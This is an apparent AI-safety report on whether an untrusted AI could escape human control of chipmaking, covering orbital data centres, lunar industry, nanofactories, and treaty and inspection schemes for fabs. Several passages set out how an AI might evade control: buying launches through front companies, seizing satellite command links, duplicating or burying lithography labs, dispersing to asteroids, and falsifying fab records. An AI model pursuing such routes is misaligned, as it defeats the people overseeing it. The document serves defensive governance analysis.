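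None of this reduces anyone's dependence on chip factories. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that the first Starmind satellite will use a version of an Nvidia server system, and that Nvidia announced a computing platform for the satellites on 1 December. SpaceX's goal is to add 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit each year. OpenAI's data centres use 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, SpaceX would need about 90 million H100-equivalents a year, more than twice the world's stock in December 2026.

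In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) doubts that SpaceX will get beyond a pilot fleet. Four independent cost models estimate that computing in orbit would cost about 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as computing on the ground. SpaceX has said its goal would take thousands of launches a year, but regulators have cleared about 145 a year for Starship, its largest rocket, which has reached orbit twice. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the launch figures are enough to support the doubt.

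Orbital data centres would also make compute denial harder, because nobody can unplug a satellite by hand and its owner has to shut it down by remote command. Riley notes that most Starmind traffic would travel by laser between satellites, and that the licence covers a backup radio link for emergency commands. If an AI took control of both links, people would have to destroy the satellite or wait for it to fail. Without repairs, its chips would gradually fail. Near 500 kilometres, the satellite would fall back to Earth within years of running out of propellant, but at 1,000 kilometres it could stay up for much longer.

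### Rockets as a chokepoint

Until an off-world industry can make everything it needs, whoever controls the rockets controls its growth, because rockets are the only way off the planet. Nobody can launch a large rocket in secret, since satellites that watch for missiles will see it. Rockets also take years to develop.

There are few launch suppliers, though more than there are for EUV machines. SpaceX carries most of the world's payloads, and in late 2026 its American competitors were struggling. Canales reports that a failure on 15 November had put the Vulcan rocket out of service, and that the next flight of Blue Origin's New Glenn had slipped to January. Amazon had planned to launch nearly half of its internet satellites on Vulcan, and had also booked flights with SpaceX, its competitor in satellite internet. But China, Russia, India, Japan and Europe have rockets too. If any one of them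 kept selling launches, an AI working through a front company could buy from it.

Launches are easy to see, but few people know what is on board. Google's satellite went up on a shared flight, and a small cargo could go up the same way under a false description. If Starship flew all 145 of its permitted launches with 100 tonnes each, the 48 tonnes needed for Metzger's smaller plan would be about 0.3% of the total. Chips are even easier to hide, since a tonne of cargo could hold more than 600,000 bare processors. Inspectors would therefore need to examine cargo before launch and be able to recognize an AI processor.

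A Moon landing would be harder to disguise, since few missions go there and radar and telescopes can follow them. But an AI might not need to disguise it. Metzger and colleagues warned that the first nation to build a self-sustaining space industry would keep a permanent lead over any nation that started later. A government that believed this might pay for the whole project and welcome an AI's help. The rockets would then fly with official approval, so the launch chokepoint would offer no protection.

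If people became suspicious, grounding the rockets would work better against a lunar industry than an embargo works against one on Earth, because nobody can smuggle chips to the Moon. In Metzger's model, an industry that cannot make its own chips needs exponentially more of them from Earth. Stopping the flights during the first decade would therefore halt its growth, although the existing machines could keep running until they wore out.

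### Once the flights no longer matter

An AI that could make chips from lunar soil could almost certainly make them more easily on Earth, which has air, plentiful water, richer ores and a great deal of working machinery. So an AI is unlikely to first become independent of human chipmakers on the Moon. The Moon's advantage to an AI would be that people could do much less to stop it there.

Metzger and colleagues expected the fifth generation to use about 10^15 joules a year, an average of 32 megawatts. That would run about 29,000 H100s if the industry used the energy for nothing else. If its energy use then tripled every year, it would exceed that of the United States after 11 years. The tripling is an extrapolation, and a shortage of ice or tin could stop it, but people on Earth could no longer do so by withholding supplies.

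People could still attack an AI's industry on the Moon, which would be vulnerable early on. The researchers suggested that all the lithography machines could be in one laboratory, which would supply chips to every other site on the Moon. Destroying that laboratory would make the industry dependent on Earth again. An AI that expected an attack would build a second laboratory as soon as it could, or bury the first.

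The plan also calls for the fifth generation to set aside materials for six spacecraft, which would carry 72 tonnes of machines and robots to the asteroid belt. Their propellant would use less than 3% of the gases and liquids the lunar industry had produced by then. The asteroids have far more metal, water and carbon than the Moon's ice deposits, and they are scattered over a much larger region, so people who wanted to stop the industry there would first have to find it.

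## Could molecular or biological machines replace chip factories?

Every route to new chips described so far requires a fab, whether in Taiwan or on the Moon. A machine that assembled processors molecule by molecule might need no scanners, photoresist or silicon wafers, so an AI that had one might not depend on the companies that sell them. Nobody has built such a machine, but living cells already build copies of themselves out of molecules, so the idea can't be dismissed as physically absurd.

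### Drexler's nanofactory

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed machines of this kind in the 1980s. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", tiny devices that would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules precisely in place. A later book, *Nanosystems* (1992), gave a more specific design for a factory that could fit on a desk.

*Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes this "nanofactory". It would take in simple molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Molecule-sized devices would carry them to the product and press each one against a chosen spot, so that a bond formed only there. Chemists call this pressing step mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about and react with whatever suitable partner they hit.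 Larger devices would join the resulting small parts into bigger ones, following a data file as a 3D printer does.

Drexler calculated that each device could perform more than a million operations a second, and that a factory could make a one-kilogram object, or enough equipment to double itself, in under three hours. If each operation adds one carbon atom, making a kilogram in that time takes about five quadrillion devices working at once. Drexler expected such speeds because small parts travel shorter distances, so a machine a million times smaller can run a million times faster.

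### The exchange with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, argued in 2001 that molecular assemblers were impossible. He said that a reaction involves many atoms, and that the "fingers" needed to control them all would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of an atom. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the letters in which Drexler and Smalley debated this.

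Drexler replied that his machines would have no such fingers, because they would position whole molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in cells, do precise chemistry this way.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, presented this as a concession. But Smalley then pointed out that enzymes work in water, and that living things cannot make a crystal of silicon, copper or steel. He asked how a machine that worked in water would make a laser or a fast memory, and said that one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. This objection matters most here because today's chips are silicon crystals with copper wiring.

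Drexler answered that the nanofactory would be dry and contain no enzymes. Its conveyors would keep molecules apart until they were meant to react, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a step still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the position, the molecules or the target. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

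In 2006 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, according to Open Philanthropy, but thought nobody could yet predict the speed, error rate or range of reactions of a molecular factory. The committee recommended funding experiments.

### What a laboratory in Ottawa has shown

The best experiments so far come from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company funded by the government and a banknote-printing company. Its researchers use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and maps the surface by measuring the tiny current that crosses the gap. They reversed this arrangement by moving a flat piece of silicon over a surface dotted with tall, identical molecules, each of which serves as both a probe and a tool.

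Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used these tools to attach carbon to silicon:

1. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon surface, which left two reactive spots.
2. They removed a protective iodine atom from a tool, exposing a pair of carbon atoms.
3. They switched off the voltage and brought the two surfaces together, 50 trillionths of a metre at a time, until the carbon bonded to the silicon.
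4. They pulled the surfaces apart. The bond between the carbon and the tool broke, and the carbon stayed on the silicon.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X, and also added a second pair to an existing one to make a chain of four atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84%, so the whole sequence would succeed about 70% of the time. At 93% per step, a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

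Whether a tool releases its carbon depends on which bond is weakest. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that on bare silicon the same tool left its carbon behind only 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They made a new tool with shorter legs and replaced the germanium atom that had held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which held the pair more strongly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials, 100 of them at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and the rest at 4 kelvin.

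Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a newsletter on cryonics (freezing bodies for later revival), concludes that these results support Drexler on the central point. Cryonics depends on hopes for this technology, so the newsletter is not neutral. The "sticky fingers" problem does seem to have been a matter of tool design. But Smalley's short list has held up so far. The demonstrated reactions remove hydrogen, remove silicon, and add carbon pairs to silicon or to each other.

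These experiments are also very far from making a processor. A run of 163 successes shows only that the failure rate is probably below 2%, and building an object in a million steps would require a rate of about one in a million, or a reliable way to correct mistakes. Blue and colleagues made a start on correction by removing some stray atoms that earlier steps had left behind.

Speed is a bigger problem. The top tenth of a micrometre of a large processor contains about 4 × 10^18 atoms. One tool placing an atom every second would take over 100 billion years, and the Ottawa researchers are much slower because they stop to take a picture after every small movement. AI can take over some of the work. Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, automated the placing of molecules with a microscope at Oak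 Ridge National Laboratory, and AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports on an AI system there that does this. But even with automation, replacing a chip factory would take quadrillions of these tools working in parallel.

### Machines that already copy themselves

Biological machines are much further ahead at copying themselves. Some bacteria double within hours using common elements and little energy. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) gives a typical yield of a ten-thousandth of a gram of new cells per joule when energy is scarce. At that yield, growing a kilogram of cells would take 10 million joules, which one H100 in a data centre uses in two and a half hours.

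Small things generally copy themselves faster than large ones. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle, who are also co-authors of the Ottawa papers, plotted copying time against mass for 126 species and nine real or proposed artificial systems. The trend was

t = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4)

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. For a bacterium weighing 10^-15 kilograms, this gives about 50 minutes, and for a 100-tonne factory, ten years. The trend is a rough one. Human cells are tiny, but even the fastest-dividing ones take about 23 hours, by the figures in Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*.

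Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast the third stage of their industrial explosion could go. Forethought expects this stage, which follows AI-directed workers and robot factories, to be nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of things. Davidson and Hadshar consider bacteria too simple to rebuild an economy, so they look at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. From this, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the fastest plausible doubling time is days or weeks.

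A rat shows that something complicated can double in six weeks, but it eats food made by other organisms and can't make most of its own vitamins. Its closure is therefore well below 100%, and a machine like it would depend on whoever supplied the food.

Davidson and Hadshar also check their answer by extrapolating from costs. They suppose that the number of robots grows a billionfold, to the most they think sunlight could power, and that robots get cheaper to make along the way. This is a weak check because it can give implausible answers. Depending on how quickly costs fall, a doubling time of one year shrinks to a few days, a few hours or less than a second.

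In her debate with Lee, Cotra thinks a biological route could come before capable robots. She imagines very intelligent AI in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories until they produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might take decades. He points out that engineers have built aeroplanes but are nowhere near building a bird, which is energy-efficient and can land on a branch.

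### Copying is not computing

Cotra suggests that future AIs' code might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours. Bacteria prove that tiny machines can copy themselves, but the evidence that such machines could run an AI is much weaker.

Researchers have computed with molecules since 1994, when Leonard Adleman of the University of Southern California used DNA to find a route through a map of seven points, which took seven days of laboratory work. In 2011 Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree at Caltech built a circuit of 130 DNA strands that calculates the square root, rounded down, of a number up to 15. The calculation took up to ten hours. A later version from another group needed less than half an hour.

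The table compares such systems with an AI chip, and with Drexler's design for a mechanical computer, which nobody has built.

| | Speed | Errors | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second | About one fault in 10^23 operations, judging by Meta's H100s | 2 × 10^-13 joules per operation |
| DNA in a test tube | Half an hour to ten hours for a small square root | Some strands react without the right input | 5 × 10^-20 joules to join two strands (Adleman's estimate) |
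| Bacterium copying its DNA | About 1,000 letters a second | About one in a billion letters | 2 × 10^-19 joules per letter |
| Drexler's design | 0.1 nanoseconds per switch | Unknown | Under 10^-21 joules per switch |

An 8-bit multiplication would take a few hundred of these molecular steps and still use thousands of times less energy than the chip does. This excludes the energy needed to make the DNA strands, and most DNA circuits use up their strands after one calculation.

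DNA circuits are far too slow to run today's AI. A large language model passes each word through about 100 layers of calculation, one after another. A DNA circuit needs half an hour to compute a small square root. If it could do a whole layer in that time, the model would produce one word every two days, while a B200 chip can produce about 80 a second. Having trillions of copies of a circuit in a test tube doesn't make up for this, because they all float among the same input molecules and so compute the same answer.

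Slow biological parts can support intelligence if there are enough of them with enough connections, as in the human brain, which uses about 20 watts. But an existing AI could not run on living neurons today, because nobody knows how to load a model's weights into them. The Australian company Cortical Labs reported in 2022 that about 800,000 neurons in a dish had improved slightly at the video game Pong. The experiment demonstrated biological computing, but the neurons learned the game somewhat as a very simple animal might, rather than running a copy of an existing AI.

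Drexler's computer would be fast as well as efficient. He calculated that it would perform 10^16 instructions per joule, roughly 2,000 times as many as the 8-bit operations a B200 performs per joule. Each switch would use less energy than the minimum needed to erase one bit at room temperature (about 3 × 10^-21 joules), so the computer would have to avoid erasing information at nearly every step. Physics allows this in principle, but the design relies on rigid parts that only a working nanofactory could make, so there is no experimental evidence for the computer's speed or error rate.

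A self-copying machine that could not compute might still help an AI by making chemicals or solar cells, which would reduce the number of suppliers the AI depended on. But the AI would still run on silicon chips, and it would need a fab to replace them.

### What the first system would need

The Ottawa experiments need an ultra-high vacuum, extreme cold, custom-built microscope hardware and molecules that chemists make specially. They also need silicon wafers and custom silicon probe chips, so for now this alternative to the chip industry still depends on it. The carbon paper alone has 47 authors, who also thank a hardware team and the people who make the probe chips.

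Biological research would need laboratories, purified chemicals, custom DNA and people to do the experiments. An AI would find these easier to get than a fab. Thousands of laboratories have the equipment, many firms sell the supplies, and contract laboratories run experiments for customers who may never visit.

None of these tools or materials is a chokepoint like the EUV scanner. Several companies sell research microscopes, and hospitals use liquid helium in MRI machines. Some of the Ottawa reactions work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which industrial gas companies get from air. A government could demand to know who was buying custom DNA, but most of the buyers would be doing ordinary research.

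People are protected at present because nobody knows how to build the machine. In 2015 Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a significant form of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to develop it. The other experts Open Philanthropy interviewed expected it to take longer. Eleven years later the longest carbon chain has four atoms, although the investment Drexler and Phoenix had in mind never came.

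The experts also disagreed about the route. Drexler favours starting with biological molecules in water and using them to build the first dry machines. Richard Jones, a physicist, told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, though he couldn't rule it out. An AI might find a way, but it would have to test its ideas in a laboratory. Until it succeeded, it would depend on its existing chips and on whoever ran the experiments.

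Once a nanofactory could make both processors and copies of itself, controlling fabs would no longer limit the AI's compute. At Drexler's speed, one gram of nanofactory would grow to a tonne in 20 doublings, or a little over two days. It would need energy and a way to get rid of heat, but its raw materials would be among the most common elements on Earth, which nobody could embargo.

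## What would it take to keep chipmaking under control?

An untrusted AI still needs a fab to get new chips, because nobody has a nanofactory, and a fab needs machines, parts and chemicals from companies that can refuse to sell. Controlling chipmaking means getting those companies, and the governments that license them, to keep refusing for as long as the AI is dangerous. Their losses from refusing would range from very little to much of their income.

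### Who would have to refuse

| What to control | Who supplies it in late 2026 | What refusing would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML, in the Netherlands | Little for one buyer, since others are waiting |
| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML, Nikon in Japan, and now Aishengna in China | About €9 billion a year for ASML if it gave up China |
| Etching, deposition and coating machines | Four large firms in the United States and Japan, plus Chinese makers | Sales that Chinese rivals would take over |
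| Advanced processors | TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC, in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China | Orders that pay for fabs costing $10 billion to $25 billion each |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, in South Korea and the United States | The return on plants they are now expanding |
| Scanner servicing | ASML, plus independent engineers for older machines | Part of the €8.2 billion ASML earned from servicing and upgrades in 2025 |
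| Photoresist | A handful of mostly Japanese firms | Little, if they can tell which customers to refuse |
| Robots and machine tools | Dozens of firms in China, Japan, Germany, the United States and elsewhere | A share of one of industry's fastest-growing markets |

Outside China, the governments of the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan could stop nearly all production of advanced AI chips. Japan makes few advanced processors, but it is a leading source of wafers, chemicals, photoresists and machines, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A fab needs all of these inputs, so a refusal to supply one is enough to stop production if nobody else sells it.

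Taiwan is an awkward member of any such group, because most countries don't recognise it as a state and it can't easily sign treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. It could accept chip inspectors in the same way.

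The cost to a supplier depends on whether it turns away one buyer or all of them. If all new fabs were halted, ASML would lose most of the roughly €25 billion a year it earns from selling machines, while everyone would share the benefit. Khan expected a similar problem with export controls on China and suggested that the United States fund research jointly with the chip industry, partly to compensate firms that lost sales and partly to win over allies.

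Robots and machine tools (which cut and shape metal) would be much harder to withhold, because too many firms make them and every car plant buys them. Withholding robots would also mean giving up a large market. If companies sell 10 million humanoid robots a year by 2035, as Bank of America expects, at the $30,000 each that Binder assumes, sales will reach $300 billion a year. A coalition would do better to control the AI chips that direct the robots.

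### Would anyone notice a secret fab?

A large modern fab is very hard to hide because its electricity use alone puts it in a small group of industrial sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) counts about fifty such sites in the United States that draw 150 megawatts or more on average, all in heavily documented industries such as oil refining, steelmaking and chipmaking. An inspector looking for an unregistered fab drawing that much power would have a short list to check.

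A fab of this size leaves other signs too:

- *Water.* It uses tens of thousands of tonnes a day, about as much as a town of 100,000 people.
- *Gases.* It needs so much nitrogen that gas companies often build a plant next door to separate it from air. It also uses silane, which catches fire in air, and arsine, which is extremely poisonous, so the owner normally needs permits and emergency plans.
- *Buildings.* The clean room can cover several football fields, with a floor of supporting equipment beneath it.
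- *Machines.* In 2025 ASML shipped only about one EUV or immersion scanner every two days. EUV scanners are enormous, and ASML's own engineers install them.

Specialized machines are probably the best sign of a chip factory. Many other factories use a lot of water and power, but only chipmakers need immersion lithography scanners.

People involved in secret chipmaking could also reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, suggests tracking experts in AI development, chip design and chipmaking. It estimates that there are hundreds to thousands of them, which seems low for chipmaking, since a single large fab can employ thousands. It concludes that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that whistleblowers may be enough to expose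 one.

The Chinese EUV programme is a partial test of whether secret chipmaking projects can be detected. Its engineers worked under false names, yet Reuters reported on the prototype within a year of its completion, before it had made a working chip. That is encouraging, but we don't know how many other projects have stayed secret.

All of these signs become weaker as the plant becomes smaller. At around 1% of a large fab's output, a plant could make enough of Google's 28-nanometre chips from 2015 in a year to match the arithmetic of 10,000 modern B200s. It would draw much more than 1% of the large fab's 150 megawatts, because even a tiny fab needs at least one of every machine and has to keep its air clean day and night. But if it drew 10%, or 15 megawatts, the inspector's list could be up to twenty times longer. By the estimates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*,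 fewer than a thousand American sites average more than about 16 megawatts.

Deliveries also reveal less about chipmaking on older processes, because owners resell used scanners and many ordinary chipmakers buy the same materials. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how useful lower-end fabs would be for making AI chips, including whether performance would fall 1.3-fold or 5-fold. Measured by electricity use, the loss for Google's old chip is close to 5-fold when arithmetic is the limit and far larger when memory speed is the limit.

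Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that a fab making leading AI chips is too large and complex to keep secret today. They expect this to change as better software reduces the computing power needed to do something dangerous. Even then, they think a hidden data centre would be harder to find than a hidden fab, so the search for existing chips would fail first. They are probably right about the order, but a fab that inspectors miss is a longer-lasting problem than a data centre they miss, because it can keep replacing chips as they wear out.

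### What inspectors would do

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, have written the most detailed plan. Their draft treaty would set up a coalition under the United States and China, with a technical body to send out inspectors. Its article on chip production has four main rules:

- Inspectors follow every AI chip from the fab, and its memory from the memory plant, through testing and packaging to a declared data centre.
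- If inspectors can't monitor a plant, it stops making AI chips.
- Members can normally sell each other AI chips, but they can sell chipmaking machines only if both the United States and China agree. Outsiders would normally get neither.
- The coalition may limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

The draft is stricter about machines than about chips because chips last only a few years, while a fab can keep making them for much longer. The drafters worry about a country that joins, builds up its chip industry and then leaves. Monitoring is feasible largely because chipmaking is so complicated and concentrated, so they would also restrict research into better ways of making AI chips.

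Countries have let foreign inspectors monitor their factories before. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years, weighing vehicles and sometimes x-raying them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras. Most current AI chips are made with a process that probably only two or three plants support, so monitoring the leading chip plants would be a much smaller job than the IAEA's.

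Recognising what comes out of the plant is harder, because a processor for an AI server looks much like any other, whereas a missile is easy to identify. Scher and colleagues note that today's AI chips stand out by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits. But a chip like Google's, which had no high-bandwidth memory, would lack the first of these signs.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, concentrates on chips that have already left the factory. Governments would treat them like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners had declared them, and officials would supervise the scrapping of old ones. These controls are meant to keep chips from terrorists and other rogue groups. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the great powers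 to restrain each other instead by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks likely to give one country dominance or to escape control.

The comparison with uranium is useful, but chips differ in two ways. They are harder to find because they don't give off radiation that instruments can detect. They also don't last, whereas uranium lasts practically forever, so the problem shrinks by itself once chip production stops. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that superpowers could compete in chipmaking instead of in superintelligence. Production would then continue, and inspectors would have more fabs to watch in more countries.

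Other proposals use some of the same tools. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, calls for an agreement among the United States, China and any other countries that have advanced fabs. These countries would create an agency like the IAEA, help other signatories manage their AI, and limit exports of advanced hardware to countries that refused to sign. Barnett and colleagues include fab shutdowns in their proposal, with satellites and electricity records used to confirm the closures. A closed fab is much easier to check than a working one, because inspectors need only see that it is cold and uses almost no power.

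Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals and counted six that would track chip production, but only three that would inspect fabs and two that would restrict exports of fab equipment. These priorities seem backwards, because tracking only covers chips made by registered fabs, and preventing unregistered fabs requires control of the equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that fab inspections could be ready in under a year if governments wanted them. Tracking materials and parts might take one to three years to set up, and it is unclear which raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking.

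### When the owners want the AI to have chips

These schemes work only if the people with authority over the fabs want to keep chips from the AI, or at least fear what will happen if they supply it. But an owner may think that the AI is perfectly safe. If a company's main product is an AI that outsiders distrust, the company can order chips, declare them and install them in a monitored data centre. The AI then gets all of the chips, even though inspectors can account for every one.

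The draft by Scher and colleagues would also require monitoring of what the chips do and ban training runs above a certain size. They concede that checking whether somebody is training a new AI is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. So control of chipmaking can enforce a decision to cut an AI off, but somebody has to make that decision, possibly against the wishes of a rich company or a powerful state.

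A state may have stronger reasons than a company to supply the AI. In an economy that doubles every year, as in Binder's calculation, a two-year head start means four times the production, including of weapons. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in building up industry and could win that race after losing the race to build the best AI. A government that was behind might take risks with an AI that others wanted to contain.

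Binder doubts that governments could prevent automated industry even if most of them wanted to. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to the next state. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both agreed to a ban, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology. Binder concludes that some country would allow it, because the temptation would never go away and any country that gave in would be vastly richer within a few years.

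Past controls on dangerous technology have worked better than this argument implies. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities and destroyed most of them under inspection. Governments have even helped their rivals with such controls. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure former Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons, because neither side wanted them to be lost or stolen.

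The record also includes serious failures. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite being poor and isolated. Companies have also broken the rules for money. During the Cold War, Western countries jointly restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, but in the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviets milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Western governments found out only years later.

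Nuclear controls have kept the number of violators small for decades but never at zero, and one violator is enough for Binder's argument to hold. The temptation to violate controls on an automated industry would also be greater, because the industry would pay for itself many times over, while a nuclear arsenal costs its owner money.

But a country that permits automated industry still has to be able to build it. For most factories, one willing government is enough, because many countries can make steel, motors and robots. An advanced fab also needs scanners, optics, memory and photoresist, and every sole supplier of one of these has to agree to sell. If the Netherlands alone refused, a willing government elsewhere would have robots but no EUV scanners.

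This protection lasts only until one government controls a complete supply chain of its own. China is by far the closest, and it will probably have its own machines for making older chips well before it has its own EUV machines. That is a good argument for making China a founder of any agreement, as Scher and colleagues propose, instead of its main target. A country that helped write the rules may still break them, but inspectors will already be in its fabs.

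Nobody knows how quickly a government that broke the rules could expand chip production. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions a rumour that TSMC's caution about spending its own money is one of the main limits on expansion, and asks what would happen if a government offered it a trillion-dollar contract. Money alone would not produce more scanners immediately, but forecasts based on how chipmakers normally invest could underestimate how fast production would grow.

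### Fabs that need no one's cooperation

Most monitoring plans rely on workers to report violations. Scher and colleagues want protection for whistleblowers, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists interviews with fab employees as a way to check compliance. Both measures lose their value as robots and software replace the workers.

Suppose a fab is secretly making chips for an untrusted AI, and each employee has one chance in a thousand of reporting it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of n employees does so is

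1 − 0.999^n

If each employee independently had a 0.1% chance of revealing a secret, the chance that at least one would reveal it is 95% with 3,000 employees, about 10% with 100, and 1% with ten. Real workers don't act independently, and many see only their own machine, so these figures aren't reliable estimates. But a large workforce clearly makes secrets harder to keep, and it can also stop the plant by walking out. Samsung's plan for an unmanned fab would remove most of the owner's risk of leaks and walkouts, and with it most of the protection that workers give everyone else.

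Binder makes a similar point about whole countries. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over their governments. A government with an automated economy and army wouldn't need them in either role, and Binder compares it to a state that lives on oil money and can ignore its people. A fab owner with no employees would have the same freedom on a smaller scale.

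Automation does help inspectors, because the software that runs a modern fab records where every container of wafers has been. This would make it difficult for a manager to run an extra batch unnoticed. But inspectors could not rely on these records if the AI they distrust were also running the software. They would then need cameras, wafer counts and power meters that the fab's own systems could not alter.

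Governments could also require a minimum human crew with the authority to halt production. Other industries accept something like this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are present. In a fab that costs $10 billion or more, even a hundred extra people would add little to the total cost. Keeping them competent would be harder than paying them. People who watch an automated plant for years without doing the work lose the ability to tell when something is wrong, and may end up asking the AI whether anything is.

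Suppliers are a more durable check than a token crew at the fab. An unmanned fab still needs photoresist every few months, and an EUV fab needs parts that only ASML and its contractors make. The suppliers' employees can refuse to provide these even when the fab has no employees of its own. This check fails only if the suppliers automate too, or if the same owner buys them all.

### Terafab

If the Terafab project in Texas succeeds, companies run by Elon Musk will make chips, robots, rockets and AI, which would go some way towards putting them all under one owner. Terafab is a joint venture of two of these companies, SpaceX and Tesla. SpaceX carries most of the world's payloads into orbit and, according to SemiWiki, owns the AI company xAI. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus.

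Musk launched the project in March 2026, and Intel joined in April. In May, Manufacturing Dive (2026) reported that SpaceX planned to spend $55 billion at first and as much as $119 billion with later phases. By August the figure for the first phase was a little over $16.8 billion, perhaps because the phase had shrunk or because SpaceX had divided the project differently. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) gives that figure and an estimate of 3,000 new jobs. The finished site would have 100 million square feet of space, which Hong (2026) says is more than five times the size of the world's largest building.

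Terafab would make and package processors and memory on one site, which normally takes several companies in several countries. The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reports that the first stage will probably use an Intel process called 14A. The chips would go into Optimus robots, Tesla's driverless taxis and SpaceX's orbital data centres.

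Musk said in October that Terafab aimed to reach volume production by the third quarter of 2028, but put "big error bars" on the date, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). That schedule would be unusually fast for a new fab. Terafab's eventual goal is a terawatt of computing a year. At OpenAI's 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent, that is about 900 million H100-equivalents a year, more than twenty times the world's stock in December 2026.

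The venture has also told equipment makers informally that it wants to produce a million wafers a month after 2032, according to a Korean newspaper report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. About 700,000 would be memory and the rest processors. If a large fab makes 50,000 wafers a month, the venture would need twenty of them. Even at $10 billion each, the bottom of the usual range for a leading-edge fab, they would cost $200 billion, well above the $119 billion in the May filing. The target is better read as an ambition than as a funded plan.

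Even a much smaller Terafab would be a problem for controls based on sales. If SpaceX makes a chip, puts it in its own satellite and runs its own AI on it, there may be no sale to license and no outside customer to check. The draft by Scher and colleagues would still cover such a chip, because its inspectors follow each chip from the fab to its installation.

Common ownership also removes people who might object. An independent chipmaker can turn down an AI company's order, and an independent launch company can refuse its cargo. Inside one group, the same managers make both decisions. If Optimus robots later took over the fab's maintenance, the 3,000 employees would lose much of their influence too. Nothing suggests that Musk intends to supply an AI that others distrust. But if the group's own AI became untrustworthy and its managers didn't notice or didn't agree, fewer outsiders could stop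 it.

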